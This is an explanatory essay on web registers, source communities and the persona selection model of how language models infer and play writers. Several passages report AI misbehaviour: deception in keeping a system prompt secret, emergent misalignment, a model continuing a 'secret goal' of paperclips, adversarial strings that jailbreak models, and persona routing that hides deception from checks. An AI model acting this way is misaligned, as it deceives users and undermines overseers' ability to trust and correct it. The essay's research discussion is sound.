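# How source community and web genre tell a language model who is speaking

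## Registers, communities and the text a language model is trained on

A large language model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from the web. The collection mixes encyclopedia articles, news reports, shop listings, sermons, question-and-answer sites and hobby forums. Each has habits of wording that let a human reader guess a good deal about the writer. Researchers disagree about whether a language model makes similar guesses, and about whether the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant works by choosing among the writers the model has learned to imitate.

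Training starts with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this trillions of times and produces a base model, which continues any text a user supplies in the same manner. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant, usually fine-tuning on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

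Facts about the writer often help a language model predict the next token. A nurse and a worried parent will describe the same fever in different words, and the difference will persist for the rest of the page. A speaker variable is an unstated property of the writer, such as expertise, age, mood or honesty, that a model could infer and use to predict the text.

### Register, topic and source

Linguists call a kind of text a register. Biber, Egbert and Davies, in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, define registers by their situation of use, which includes who takes part, whether they speak or write, and what they are trying to do. A register's typical wording follows from that situation. A recipe is full of commands because its reader is following it while cooking, and a news report uses the past tense because it recounts events.

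In strict usage, genre refers to conventions that a text's function does not dictate, like the "Dear Sir" at the head of a letter. But readers notice both genre and register, and Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) observe in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* that researchers who classify web text use the two terms interchangeably.

Register is separate from topic. Biber and colleagues give the example of a web search for "horses", which returns an encyclopedia article, a newspaper story, a page of fun facts for children and a guide to equine health care. All of these are about horses, but readers can easily tell them apart.

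In print, the publication usually indicates the register, since news appears in newspapers and recipes in cookbooks. A web page often has no such sign, and preparing training data removes some of the signs that exist. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, describe a collection of about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages. Their software removes menus and other repeated page elements, and they set it to discard tables and reader comments too. A model trained on this text has to recognise the kind of page mostly from its wording.

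### One subject written four ways

Many websites keep their accounts in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the query, the visitor can type something that the database will obey as a command. Security people call this SQL injection. A textbook might treat it like this:

> SQL injection is a vulnerability in which an application puts untrusted input into a query without separating data from code. Section 7.3 presents the standard defence, the parameterised query.

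On a question-and-answer site, someone whose login page has stopped working might get this answer:

> Don't build the query by gluing strings together. Use a parameterised query, as below, and names like O'Brien will stop breaking your login. It also closes an injection hole, so check your other forms.

A reply in a forum thread could run:

> lol we had this on the shop site for two years and nobody noticed. patch it before you tell the boss, ask me how i know

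The fourth version comes from a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF. This is a security competition in which the organisers hide a short secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and a team scores by breaking in and submitting the string. A CTF writeup is the account that a player or team publishes afterwards of how they solved a task, often with the dead ends left in:

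> Web, 200 points. A quote mark in the username box gave a database error, so our input was going straight into the query. Lost an hour on the wrong table, then found the flag in the admin's notes.

Nearly everything about the writer changes across these passages except the topic. The textbook's abstract definition and numbered cross-reference suggest a specialist with an editor, addressing students who will read the book in order. The person answering the question shows expertise by diagnosing a stranger's bug from one surname, and wants the login to work by this afternoon. The forum writer has had the same problem, which is weaker evidence of skill, and offers sympathy more than instruction. The writeup's author doesn't explain "Web, 200 points" because the readers are other players, who know that it gives a task's category and value.

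The writers also differ in their attitude to rules. The textbook and the answer treat the hole as a defect to fix. The forum writer jokes about keeping it from an employer. The CTF player is pleased to have broken into a system, and the people who built it fully consented. Only "200 points" and "flag" reveal that consent, and a reader who missed them would mistake the author for a criminal.

The subject is hard to study because several things vary together across these passages. Format is the layout and function of a document apart from its topic, such as a numbered section, an answer with code beneath it, a comment in a thread, or a report headed by a score. Source community is the group or website a text comes from, with its shared habits of writing. One community can produce several registers, as when CTF players publish writeups and also argue on a forum, and one register can come from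 many communities, as when CTF players and gardeners both write forum posts. Provenance is where a training document came from, whether a label such as a web address states it or the model has to infer it.

None of these is the individual author, since a single engineer could write all four passages in a week. What would stay the same across them, perhaps a dry humour or a dislike of shortcuts, belongs to the engineer's persona, meaning the traits, values and style that persist across a speaker's texts. Register mainly describes the situation, and it is indirect evidence about the writer because different people tend to end up in different situations.

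### Ways of speaking that signal a type of person

Sociolinguists have long studied that link between forms and people. In *The social life of cultural value*, Agha (2006) uses the term enregisterment for the process behind it, by which a set of forms within a language becomes socially recognisable as a register and acquires cultural values. Agha's example is Received Pronunciation, the accent that became an emblem of status in Britain.

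In a more recent case, from a chapter that follows Agha and Frog's *An Introduction to Registers of Communication*, Agha compares two ways of talking among young people in Copenhagen. "Integrated" speech has longer vowels, standard word order and polite phrases, and listeners associate it with wealth, academic skill and self-possession. "Street" speech has shorter vowels, swearing, and words from languages such as Turkish and Arabic, and listeners associate it with toughness and masculinity. Speakers can switch between ways of talking as the audience changes. One pupil, Israh, resisted using Arabic in a presentation to teachers and researchers, but used it freely, including curses, with classmates in the same room.

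Agha also argues that a register is more than a list of its forms. A particular way of pronouncing "t" and an Arabic loanword can suggest the same sort of person because of how people respond to such speech and describe it, not because of anything in the forms themselves. The web contains plenty of commentary on how people speak and write, from jokes about lawyers' prose to complaints that an answer reads like a manual, so a language model could in principle learn the stereotype along with the forms.

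### The CORE scheme

Measuring any of this across the web requires a list of registers that covers the web. The standard list comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which Biber and colleagues assembled from 48,571 web pages. They first asked ordinary web users to name each page's register, but agreement fell below 50 percent in some cases, so they switched to a series of simpler questions. Raters first decided whether the text began as speech or writing. If it began as writing, they decided whether several people were interacting or an author was addressing readers. If an author was addressing readers, they decided whether the purpose was to narrate, inform, give an opinion, persuade with facts, instruct, or express oneself in verse or song. Raters then chose a narrower category, called the subregister.

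Four of the 908 paid raters judged each page. At least three of the four agreed on the main register for about 69 percent of pages, and on the subregister for about 51 percent. Interactive discussion was among the easiest categories to recognise.

The English corpus had eight main registers and more than forty subregisters. Henriksson and colleagues use a trimmed version of this scheme for 16 languages, with 25 classes (nine main registers and 16 subregisters). The ninth main register, machine-translated text, was added with the non-English corpora. Burchell and colleagues used a classifier based on the trimmed scheme to label their training collection, and the right-hand column shows the results for English.

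| Main register | Subregisters | Share of English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article; research article; description of a thing or person; FAQ; legal terms | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News report; sports report; narrative blog | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell; news and opinion blog or editorial | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | None | 6.5% |
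| Opinion | Review; opinion blog; religious blog or sermon; advice | 5.4% |
| Machine-translated | None | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | None | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interview | 0.2% |
| More than one label | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

These shares depend heavily on how researchers sample and count pages. Biber and colleagues found their pages through Google searches and counted only those on which three raters agreed. They classed 31.2 percent as narrative and only 1.6 percent as informational persuasion. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) put narrative at 36.5 percent of the same corpus. Henriksson and colleagues note that broad web crawls pick up more commercial pages than Google searches do. A register with a small share can still contain a lot of text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025)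 trained small models on one register at a time, and they counted roughly 314 billion tokens of English interactive discussion in a less heavily filtered version of the collection that Burchell and colleagues describe.

Documents with more than one label are hybrids. Henriksson and colleagues reproduce a Swedish page that opens with the writer's breakfast before a morning of berry-picking and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. Other hybrids blend their purposes throughout, as when a blogger recounts an event and argues about it in the same sentences. Biber and colleagues have good reason to treat hybrids as real mixtures rather than raters' mistakes. When raters split evenly between two main registers, only seven of the 28 possible pairings were common, whereas careless rating would have spread the splits across more pairings.

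The scheme does not fully separate the four passages on SQL injection. The textbook passage fits informational description. The question-and-answer site and the forum both fall under interactive discussion, and the 25-class version has no subregister to separate them. CTF writeups have no class of their own, and a classifier would probably label one as a narrative, a set of instructions, or a hybrid of the two. A register label can therefore hide the differences in expertise and attitude that a reader would notice first, so a finding about registers may not hold for source communities.

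Even so, the wording of a page carries a lot of information about its register. Henriksson and colleagues fine-tuned the language model XLM-R to assign the 25 classes from roughly the first 512 tokens of a page. It reached an average F1 score of 77 percent across five languages (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the system finds). Mixtral, a model pretrained to predict the next token, reached 74 percent after similar fine-tuning. Scores rose above 90 percent once the researchers removed pages with doubtful labels, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the pages themselves. When they left a language out of the fine-tuning data and tested on it, XLM-R still averaged 70 percent, so it had learned more about registers than a list of telltale words in one language.

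### Looking inside a model

Those classifiers learned from pages that people had labelled, but a base model gets no such labels. To find out whether it infers anything about the writer on its own, researchers need to examine its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict some property of the text or its writer. If it succeeds on texts it has not seen, the activations contain that information, although the model may never use it.

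A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a language model's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a name such as "legal prose" or "sarcasm" is their interpretation.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. This tests whether the direction has the causal effect attributed to it. If adding a supposed "expert" direction doesn't make the answers more expert, the direction either represents something else or doesn't affect the answers.

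A language model trained on enough textbooks, answers, forum threads and CTF writeups will continue each in the appropriate style, but that does little to show whether it has learned four kinds of writer or only four distributions of words. The harder cases are those the original text doesn't cover, such as what the forum writer would do on finding a lost wallet, or whether the CTF player would break into a system without permission.

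## The view that models infer a writer and post-training selects one

One answer to the question about the lost wallet is that the model has learned a kind of person. On this view, pretraining teaches a model which sorts of writer produce which sorts of text, so when it reads something new, it infers the likely writer and continues as that writer would. Post-training then makes the Assistant the speaker in a chat. The Assistant is the character whose turns a chat model writes, as distinct from the network that writes them. Researchers and essayists developed the view between 2022 and 2026. Some make claims about the inside of the network, while others offer only a vocabulary for its behaviour.

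### Inferring an author from a text

Web text is full of contradictions, but a single document usually comes from one person with one set of beliefs. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) asks what a model must learn in order to predict such text, and gives the example of a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To finish the sentence plausibly, the model has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, which requires more than grammar and botany.

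Andreas claims that while predicting the next word, models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says. An experiment could refute either claim, because both concern what happens inside the network.

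Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. Its A-authors believe one set of propositions, its B-authors believe another, and its O-authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten propositions by one author. Andreas trained a small network of an older design on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-author, 33 percent with a B-author, and 36 percent only with an O-author, close to the even split among authors in the training data. A probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, it generated A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

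So next-token prediction can teach a network to keep track of an author without labels. But the articles in this encyclopedia differ only in author type. On the real web, a network could track topic or layout instead.

Andreas also cites an experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and setting its value controlled whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews. The neuron represented only an opinion of one product, which is much narrower than a persona.

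Neither claim implies that the language model itself is a person. The encyclopedia network's articles contradict one another, so Andreas concludes that the network has no coherent beliefs about its toy world, although it can write like an author who does.

### The chatbot as a character

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus named the two sides of this separation between network and speaker. The simulator is the network and the procedure that repeatedly picks a next token and adds it to the text. A simulacrum is any character that appears in the resulting text.

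*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied these terms to chatbots. A developer can make a rough chatbot from a base model by placing a hidden script before the user's first message. The script introduces a conversation with an assistant and includes sample dialogue. The base model continues the script as the assistant plausibly would, drawing on the novels, interviews and screenplays in its training data.

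Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is less like an actor who knows the part beforehand than an improviser who starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the scene goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then gives up guessing, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which it could not do if it had chosen one at the start.

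They take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally, so their account is harder to refute than Andreas's but explains less. But they deny that there is a true self beneath the roles, and describe the chatbot's behavior as "role-play all the way down". In their view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has drawn out a character that the training text makes possible.

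Their paper concentrates on base models. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) discusses commercial assistants and argues that post-training had very little character to work with. Developers asked for someone helpful, honest and harmless and left most other traits open. Models filled the gaps, partly from what people had written about chatbots. Developers who train an assistant are therefore always "making some guy", whether or not they think of it that way.

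The first AI assistants are a difficulty for the idea that post-training selects a writer. Forum regulars and CTF players left many pages for a model to learn from, but no community of helpful AI assistants had been posting on the web before developers built the first ones. Post-training had to assemble such a writer from similar characters, such as patient experts and fictional robots, rather than simply pick one out of the training data.

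### What the persona selection model claims

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, bring these ideas together under one name. ("Model" here means a theory, not a network.) They make two claims:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text.
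2. Post-training refines the network's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and people who use a chatbot are mainly interacting with that persona.

The Assistant's traits therefore largely explain how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues also describe this in terms of probability. After pretraining, the network has a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence that strengthens the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply and weakens the others. A range of hypotheses remains after post-training, so the conversation and chance still affect which version of the Assistant appears.

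The theory allows post-training to teach new skills as well as select a persona, since no persona in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for operating software tools. It also allows the Assistant's character to vary with the prompt. If a user fills a prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, the network has overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything, and it often continues the pattern.

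The network can stop writing as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's assistants, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a programmer's notebook file. Marks and colleagues do not say that the network always plays the Assistant well, or that the persona explains everything a chatbot does.

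Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, places the refinements made in post-training "roughly within the space of existing personas". How far they can depart from that space before "selection" becomes the wrong word is partly a mathematical question.

### Speakers as a weighted mixture

Let *s* stand for a possible speaker. A model that predicts text by inferring its speaker computes

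> p(next word | text so far) = Σₛ p(s | text so far) × p(next word | s, text so far)

The sum adds up each speaker's probability for the next word, weighted by the probability that this speaker wrote the text so far.

Suppose a model is given a short passage about SQL injection and assigns probabilities to three of the speakers from the earlier example. All the numbers here are invented. The prior is a speaker's probability before the passage, and the likelihood is the probability that this speaker would write exactly these words. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each speaker and divides by the sum of these products, 0.0071, to give the posterior, the speaker's probability after the passage.

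| Speaker | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior minus prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| Question-and-answer site | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.0016 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| CTF writeup | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.70 | +0.60 |

The writeup began as the least likely source and is now the most likely, which changes the prediction. If the next word has a 0.1 percent chance of being "flag" in the textbook, 0.2 percent in the answer and 20 percent in the writeup, the model's probability for "flag" rises from about 2 percent with the prior weights to about 14 percent with the posterior weights.

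Real networks do not keep a table of speakers. The formula also holds for any way of sorting text into kinds, so *s* could also stand for a topic or a page layout. It describes what inferring a writer would involve, but only experiments can show whether a network actually infers one.

### What one training step does

The same numbers show what happens if developers train on the passage. Suppose each speaker has a score *a(s)*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

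> w(s) = exp a(s) / Σₖ exp a(k)

These weights are the priors in the table. The model gives the passage the probability P = Σₛ w(s)L(s) = 0.0071, where *L(s)* is the likelihood for speaker *s*. To raise log P, a training step changes each score in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which log P rises with that score.

Raising *a(s)* slightly increases that speaker's weight at the rate w(s)(1 − w(s)) and reduces every other weight *w(k)* at the rate w(s)w(k). The combined effect on P is w(s)L(s) − w(s)P. Dividing by P gives the effect on log P:

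> ∂ log P / ∂a(s) = w(s)L(s)/P − w(s) = posterior − prior

The table's last column is therefore the gradient. A step of size 1 would raise the writeup's weight from 0.10 to about 0.22. The question-and-answer site loses weight even though it fits the passage four times as well as the textbook does, because a speaker gains weight only when its likelihood is above the mixture's average. This is selection because the step changes only the speakers' shares, not how they write.

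But the step has another effect. Each speaker's likelihood depends on further parameters, θ(s), that control how the speaker writes. The gradient on those is

> ∂ log P / ∂θ(s) = posterior(s) × ∂ log L(s) / ∂θ(s)

Training therefore also changes each speaker to make it more likely to write this passage, and weights each change by the speaker's posterior probability. The weights are 0.70 for the CTF writer, 0.23 for the question-and-answer writer and 0.07 for the textbook author. The same training step raises the probability of the CTF writer and changes what that writer is likely to write.

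Which effect is larger depends on how sensitive the network is to each kind of change, so it can't be determined from the mathematics alone. The balance also shifts during training. Suppose the writeup's weight has reached 0.9 and the other two speakers have 0.05 each. The same passage now gives a selection gradient of only about 0.09 on the writeup, while the writeup's rewriting weight is 0.99. In this simple picture, long training on consistent examples eventually mostly alters a speaker that is already selected.

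Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses that the base model already held, and think it is too strong. Post-trained networks contain some SAE features that their base models lack, often related to refusing requests or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study they cite, these made up less than 1 percent of features, but that figure does not measure how much of an assistant's behaviour depends on them.

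### The kind of character who would say that

In practice, Marks and colleagues reduce the theory to a question about each training example: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In terms of the mixture, the answer is the speakers who were more likely than average to give that reply.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its assistant to keep secret its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places at the start of a chat. The company could train the assistant to claim not to know the instructions, or to say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but only a character willing to lie would give the first, so they predict that training on it will make the Assistant more dishonest elsewhere. They use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment,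 in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour, and to explain why the effect weakens when the training prompts explicitly request the bad behaviour.

They also cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of a character can evidently change how a model plays it. But Pangolin was a new character, so the experiment shows a model building a character from facts, and is weaker evidence that models select characters they already learned in pretraining.

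Marks and colleagues also cite as evidence behaviours that nobody seems to have trained into assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, managing a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Marks and colleagues think the networks draw on human personas when they simulate the Assistant, and sometimes leave the human parts in.

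The sugar answer is weak evidence. People explaining nutrition routinely write "our ancestors", and a model that had learned only the phrasing of such articles would do the same. The blazer is stronger evidence, because it suits a person making a delivery and is useless to a vending-machine program. But the model might still have learned the patterns of customer-service messages without representing anyone who writes them.

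In another example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. This is the standard goal of a runaway AI in stories and thought experiments, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded it. The result suggests that the model draws on such sources when it has to supply a motive for an AI. It is not evidence that the Assistant had this goal beforehand, because the researchers' opening already implied that it had a secret goal.

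### Mistakes that no person would make

If a chatbot behaves like a character drawn from human writing, its inhuman behaviour needs explaining. Assistants have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself.

Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known the right temperature, but in both cases the author is still writing a character. If the digits were a coded message to the reader, the dialogue would serve some other purpose. Marks and colleagues believe that most strange mistakes happen when a network attempts to portray a knowledgeable assistant but lacks the ability. For the sum, they suggest that the network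 represents an Assistant who says no to trick questions and also knows arithmetic, and that it fails to reconcile the two traits.

Inability is a good explanation for why models miscount the r's in "strawberry". It is less convincing for why they say 9.11 is larger than 9.9, because the models that make this mistake can do much harder mathematics.

Adversarial strings are harder for this theory to explain. Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that any network models the Assistant as especially willing to help users who type gibberish. They liken the attack to getting a story's author drunk, and suggest that the strings exploit a fault in the network and force the reply to begin with agreement. The theory applies again after that, since a character who has agreed to help will probably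 go on helping.

This may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. Its defenders can always explain inhuman behaviour by saying that the network was playing a human-like character badly. To rule that out, researchers would need separate evidence of what the network can do.

The interpretability evidence has a similar weakness. SAEs trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too. Features that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers add them. Researchers have also found directions for assistant-like character and for particular traits that seem to come from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones, and the evidence for the theory will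 look stronger than it is.

### Whether anything besides the persona has goals

The authors leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. They care most about agency, by which they roughly mean preferring some future outcomes, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those outcomes about. If all of a chatbot's agency belongs to the Assistant, developers can make the chatbot safe by giving the Assistant good intentions.

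One extreme is the popular image of the network as a shoggoth, an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could in principle drop it to pursue its own goals. The other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system or the laws of physics. On this view, the network runs the simulation, and only the characters can have goals.

Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. They imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the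 truth, but the system as a whole would still deceive its users, and examining each persona's honesty would not reveal the deception.

In other possible cases, the goals are still human-like but don't belong to the Assistant. Another persona might be playing the Assistant, and its own aims might distort the performance. The network might also be generating a story in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad, even though the Assistant has no plan to do so.

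Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to explain most agency. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. It is also probably easier for training to adapt an existing capacity for simulating people than to build a separate agent, especially when the task is to talk as a helpful and knowledgeable person would. However, networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without any text from which to learn personas. Donoway and colleagues also found that small language models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch.

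A coin-flip experiment addresses the question more directly. The researchers wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a dice problem and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped. The base model usually gave each result about an even chance.

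The network was predicting the user's words, so if it merely played the Assistant in the Assistant's turns, it should have shown no preference. The result counts against treating a post-trained network as a pure predictor of text. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have influenced everything the network writes, and Marks and colleagues accept that either explanation fits.

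Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the theory will last, since more post-training gives a network more chance to develop goals that no persona has. Developers greatly increased the scale of post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find the theory less useful at the end of the year. In April 2026, however, nostalgebraist reported in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* an impression that assistants' personas were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable. The theory allows for an inconsistent Assistant, but the less consistent the Assistant is, the less anyone can predict by asking what it would do.

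## The view that source means topic and format, with no writer inferred

Suppose the *s* in the mixture formula stands for a kind of page. A model reading the CTF writeup about SQL injection could detect its topic (web security), format (a report headed by a score) and level of polish, and predict the next word from those alone, without inferring anything about the player who wrote it.

Most researchers who choose training data treat this view as a working assumption, though hardly anyone defends it as a theory of language models. They sort web pages by topic, format or some measure of quality, train models on different selections, and compare the models' test scores. They can do this without deciding whether a model has any picture of who wrote a page. But if topic, format and quality account for a source's entire effect on a model, an inferred writer isn't needed to explain that effect.

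The main argument for this view is that it explains a model's predictions with fewer assumptions. "200 points" and "flag" appear together in capture-the-flag (CTF) writeups, so a model that has learned the layout of a writeup can predict one from the other without representing a player. A format can also include an attitude. Product pages contain praise for products, so a model that has learned the format will write praise whether or not it represents a salesperson.

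Models also rely heavily on topic when they judge a text's genre. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave chat models five example passages from a pair of genres, such as reviews and news, and asked them to sort new passages. GPT-4o sorted 90.4 percent correctly when the examples shared the new passages' topic, but 68.8 percent when they came from other topics, where guessing would score 50. Detailed instructions to ignore topic and attend to tone, sentence structure and purpose raised the lower score to 76 percent. These 2024 models could evidently separate genre from topic to some extent, but did not do so reliably unprompted. The experiment tested only how models label text, and they may use different cues when they continue it.

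### How a classifier labels a page

To study the effect of source, researchers need labels for billions of pages, far more than people can read. They start with a sample that people have labelled and use it to fine-tune an encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into a list of numbers. The fine-tuned encoder gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and a page receives every label whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

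The threshold determines whether a page gets one label, several or none. At 0.4, a page that scores 0.6 for narrative and 0.5 for opinion gets both labels and counts as a hybrid, while a page that scores below 0.4 for everything gets none. Burchell and colleagues used 0.4 for their English figures, and they publish the scores so that other researchers can set a different threshold.

The register classifier's F1 score averages 77 percent but varies widely by register. Henriksson and colleagues found it most accurate on machine-translated and narrative pages and least accurate on lyrics and speech. It was also below average on opinion and how-to pages. Its main difficulty with hybrid pages is recognizing them as hybrids. The best score, 79 percent, came from a version trained only on single-register pages, even though the test pages included hybrids.

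Henriksson and colleagues also extracted the words that most influenced the classifier. For interactive discussion in English, these included words related to the format, such as "answers", "question" and "thread", but also topic words such as "cycling" and "rescue". Selecting pages by register therefore also selects for some topics.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate topic from format. Their system, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, comment section or personal blog. A large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model with 140 million parameters was trained to reproduce those labels. On pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, the small one matched it on 93.5 percent of topics and 91.8 percent of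 formats. Those are the easier pages, and the figures measure agreement with the large model, not whether the labels are correct.

The small network takes a page's web address as input along with its text. Without the address, agreement on format fell to 88.9 percent, so the address carries some information about format. This matters for experiments that place web addresses before training documents. WebOrganizer also has no hybrid formats, so a page that tells a story and then gives a recipe has to go under whichever format is more prominent. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels in future.

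Topic and format were nearly independent. They scored about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that knowing one determines the other. When Wettig and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar pages without predefined classes, the groups followed topic much more closely than format.

### One register per model

Myntti and colleagues used the register labels to train separate models of 1.71 billion parameters. They trained one on each of the nine main registers, one on each of two subregisters (news reports and descriptions of a thing or person), and one on a hybrid register, pages labelled as both how-to and informational description. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, with some repetition where a register had too little text. They then compared the models with a baseline, trained on an unfiltered sample of the whole collection,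 on nine multiple-choice tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| How-to and informational hybrid | 46.5% |
| Unfiltered sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
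| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News report | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

News did badly even though professionals write and edit it. Opinion came fourth, counting the unfiltered sample. The hybrid was the only single category to beat that sample, and it also beat both registers it combines. Myntti and colleagues conclude that hybrid pages may have qualities that neither register has on its own.

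They next mixed categories in equal parts. A mixture of the hybrid, how-to text and descriptions scored 46.6 percent, level with FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web text. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5 percent, the best result in the study, and adding narrative as well gave 47.2 percent. Adding forum discussion then lowered it to 46.4 percent, and finally adding speech gave 46.5 percent. Discussion and speech may harm these abilities, or they may have taken space from more useful text, since each addition shrank every other share.

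Myntti and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so gaps of less than a point are weak evidence. The nine-point gap between opinion and lyrics is much more reliable, although none of the tests measures songwriting ability.

The individual tests are more informative than the averages. The how-to model beat almost all the others at choosing sensible endings for passages and at physical reasoning, such as questions about handling everyday objects, but it was among the worst on world knowledge. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but scored barely above chance on the harder science questions. The informational description model did best on science and academic subjects.

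Content can explain all of this. Instructions describe what happens to objects when people handle them, and stories describe what people do and why. A model can learn from stories that insults cause hurt feelings without representing any storyteller. The social result also rests on small gains, since even the models that improved most on that test rose only about three points over the whole of training.

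An inferred writer could also explain the same scores, because people who write instructions know how things work, and a model that writes as they do would draw on what they know. Multiple-choice accuracy can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on content.

### Choosing a mixture of topics and formats

Registers differ in subject matter as well as form, so the effects that Myntti and colleagues found may partly be effects of topic. Wettig and colleagues could vary topic and format separately. They chose their training mixtures in four steps:

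1. They trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of formats.
2. They fitted a statistical model that predicts, from a mixture's proportions, how well a tiny model will do on two tests. One is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the other is HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage.
3. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted result, without increasing any format's share more than 6.5 times.
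4. They repeated the process for topics and multiplied the two sets of shares together.

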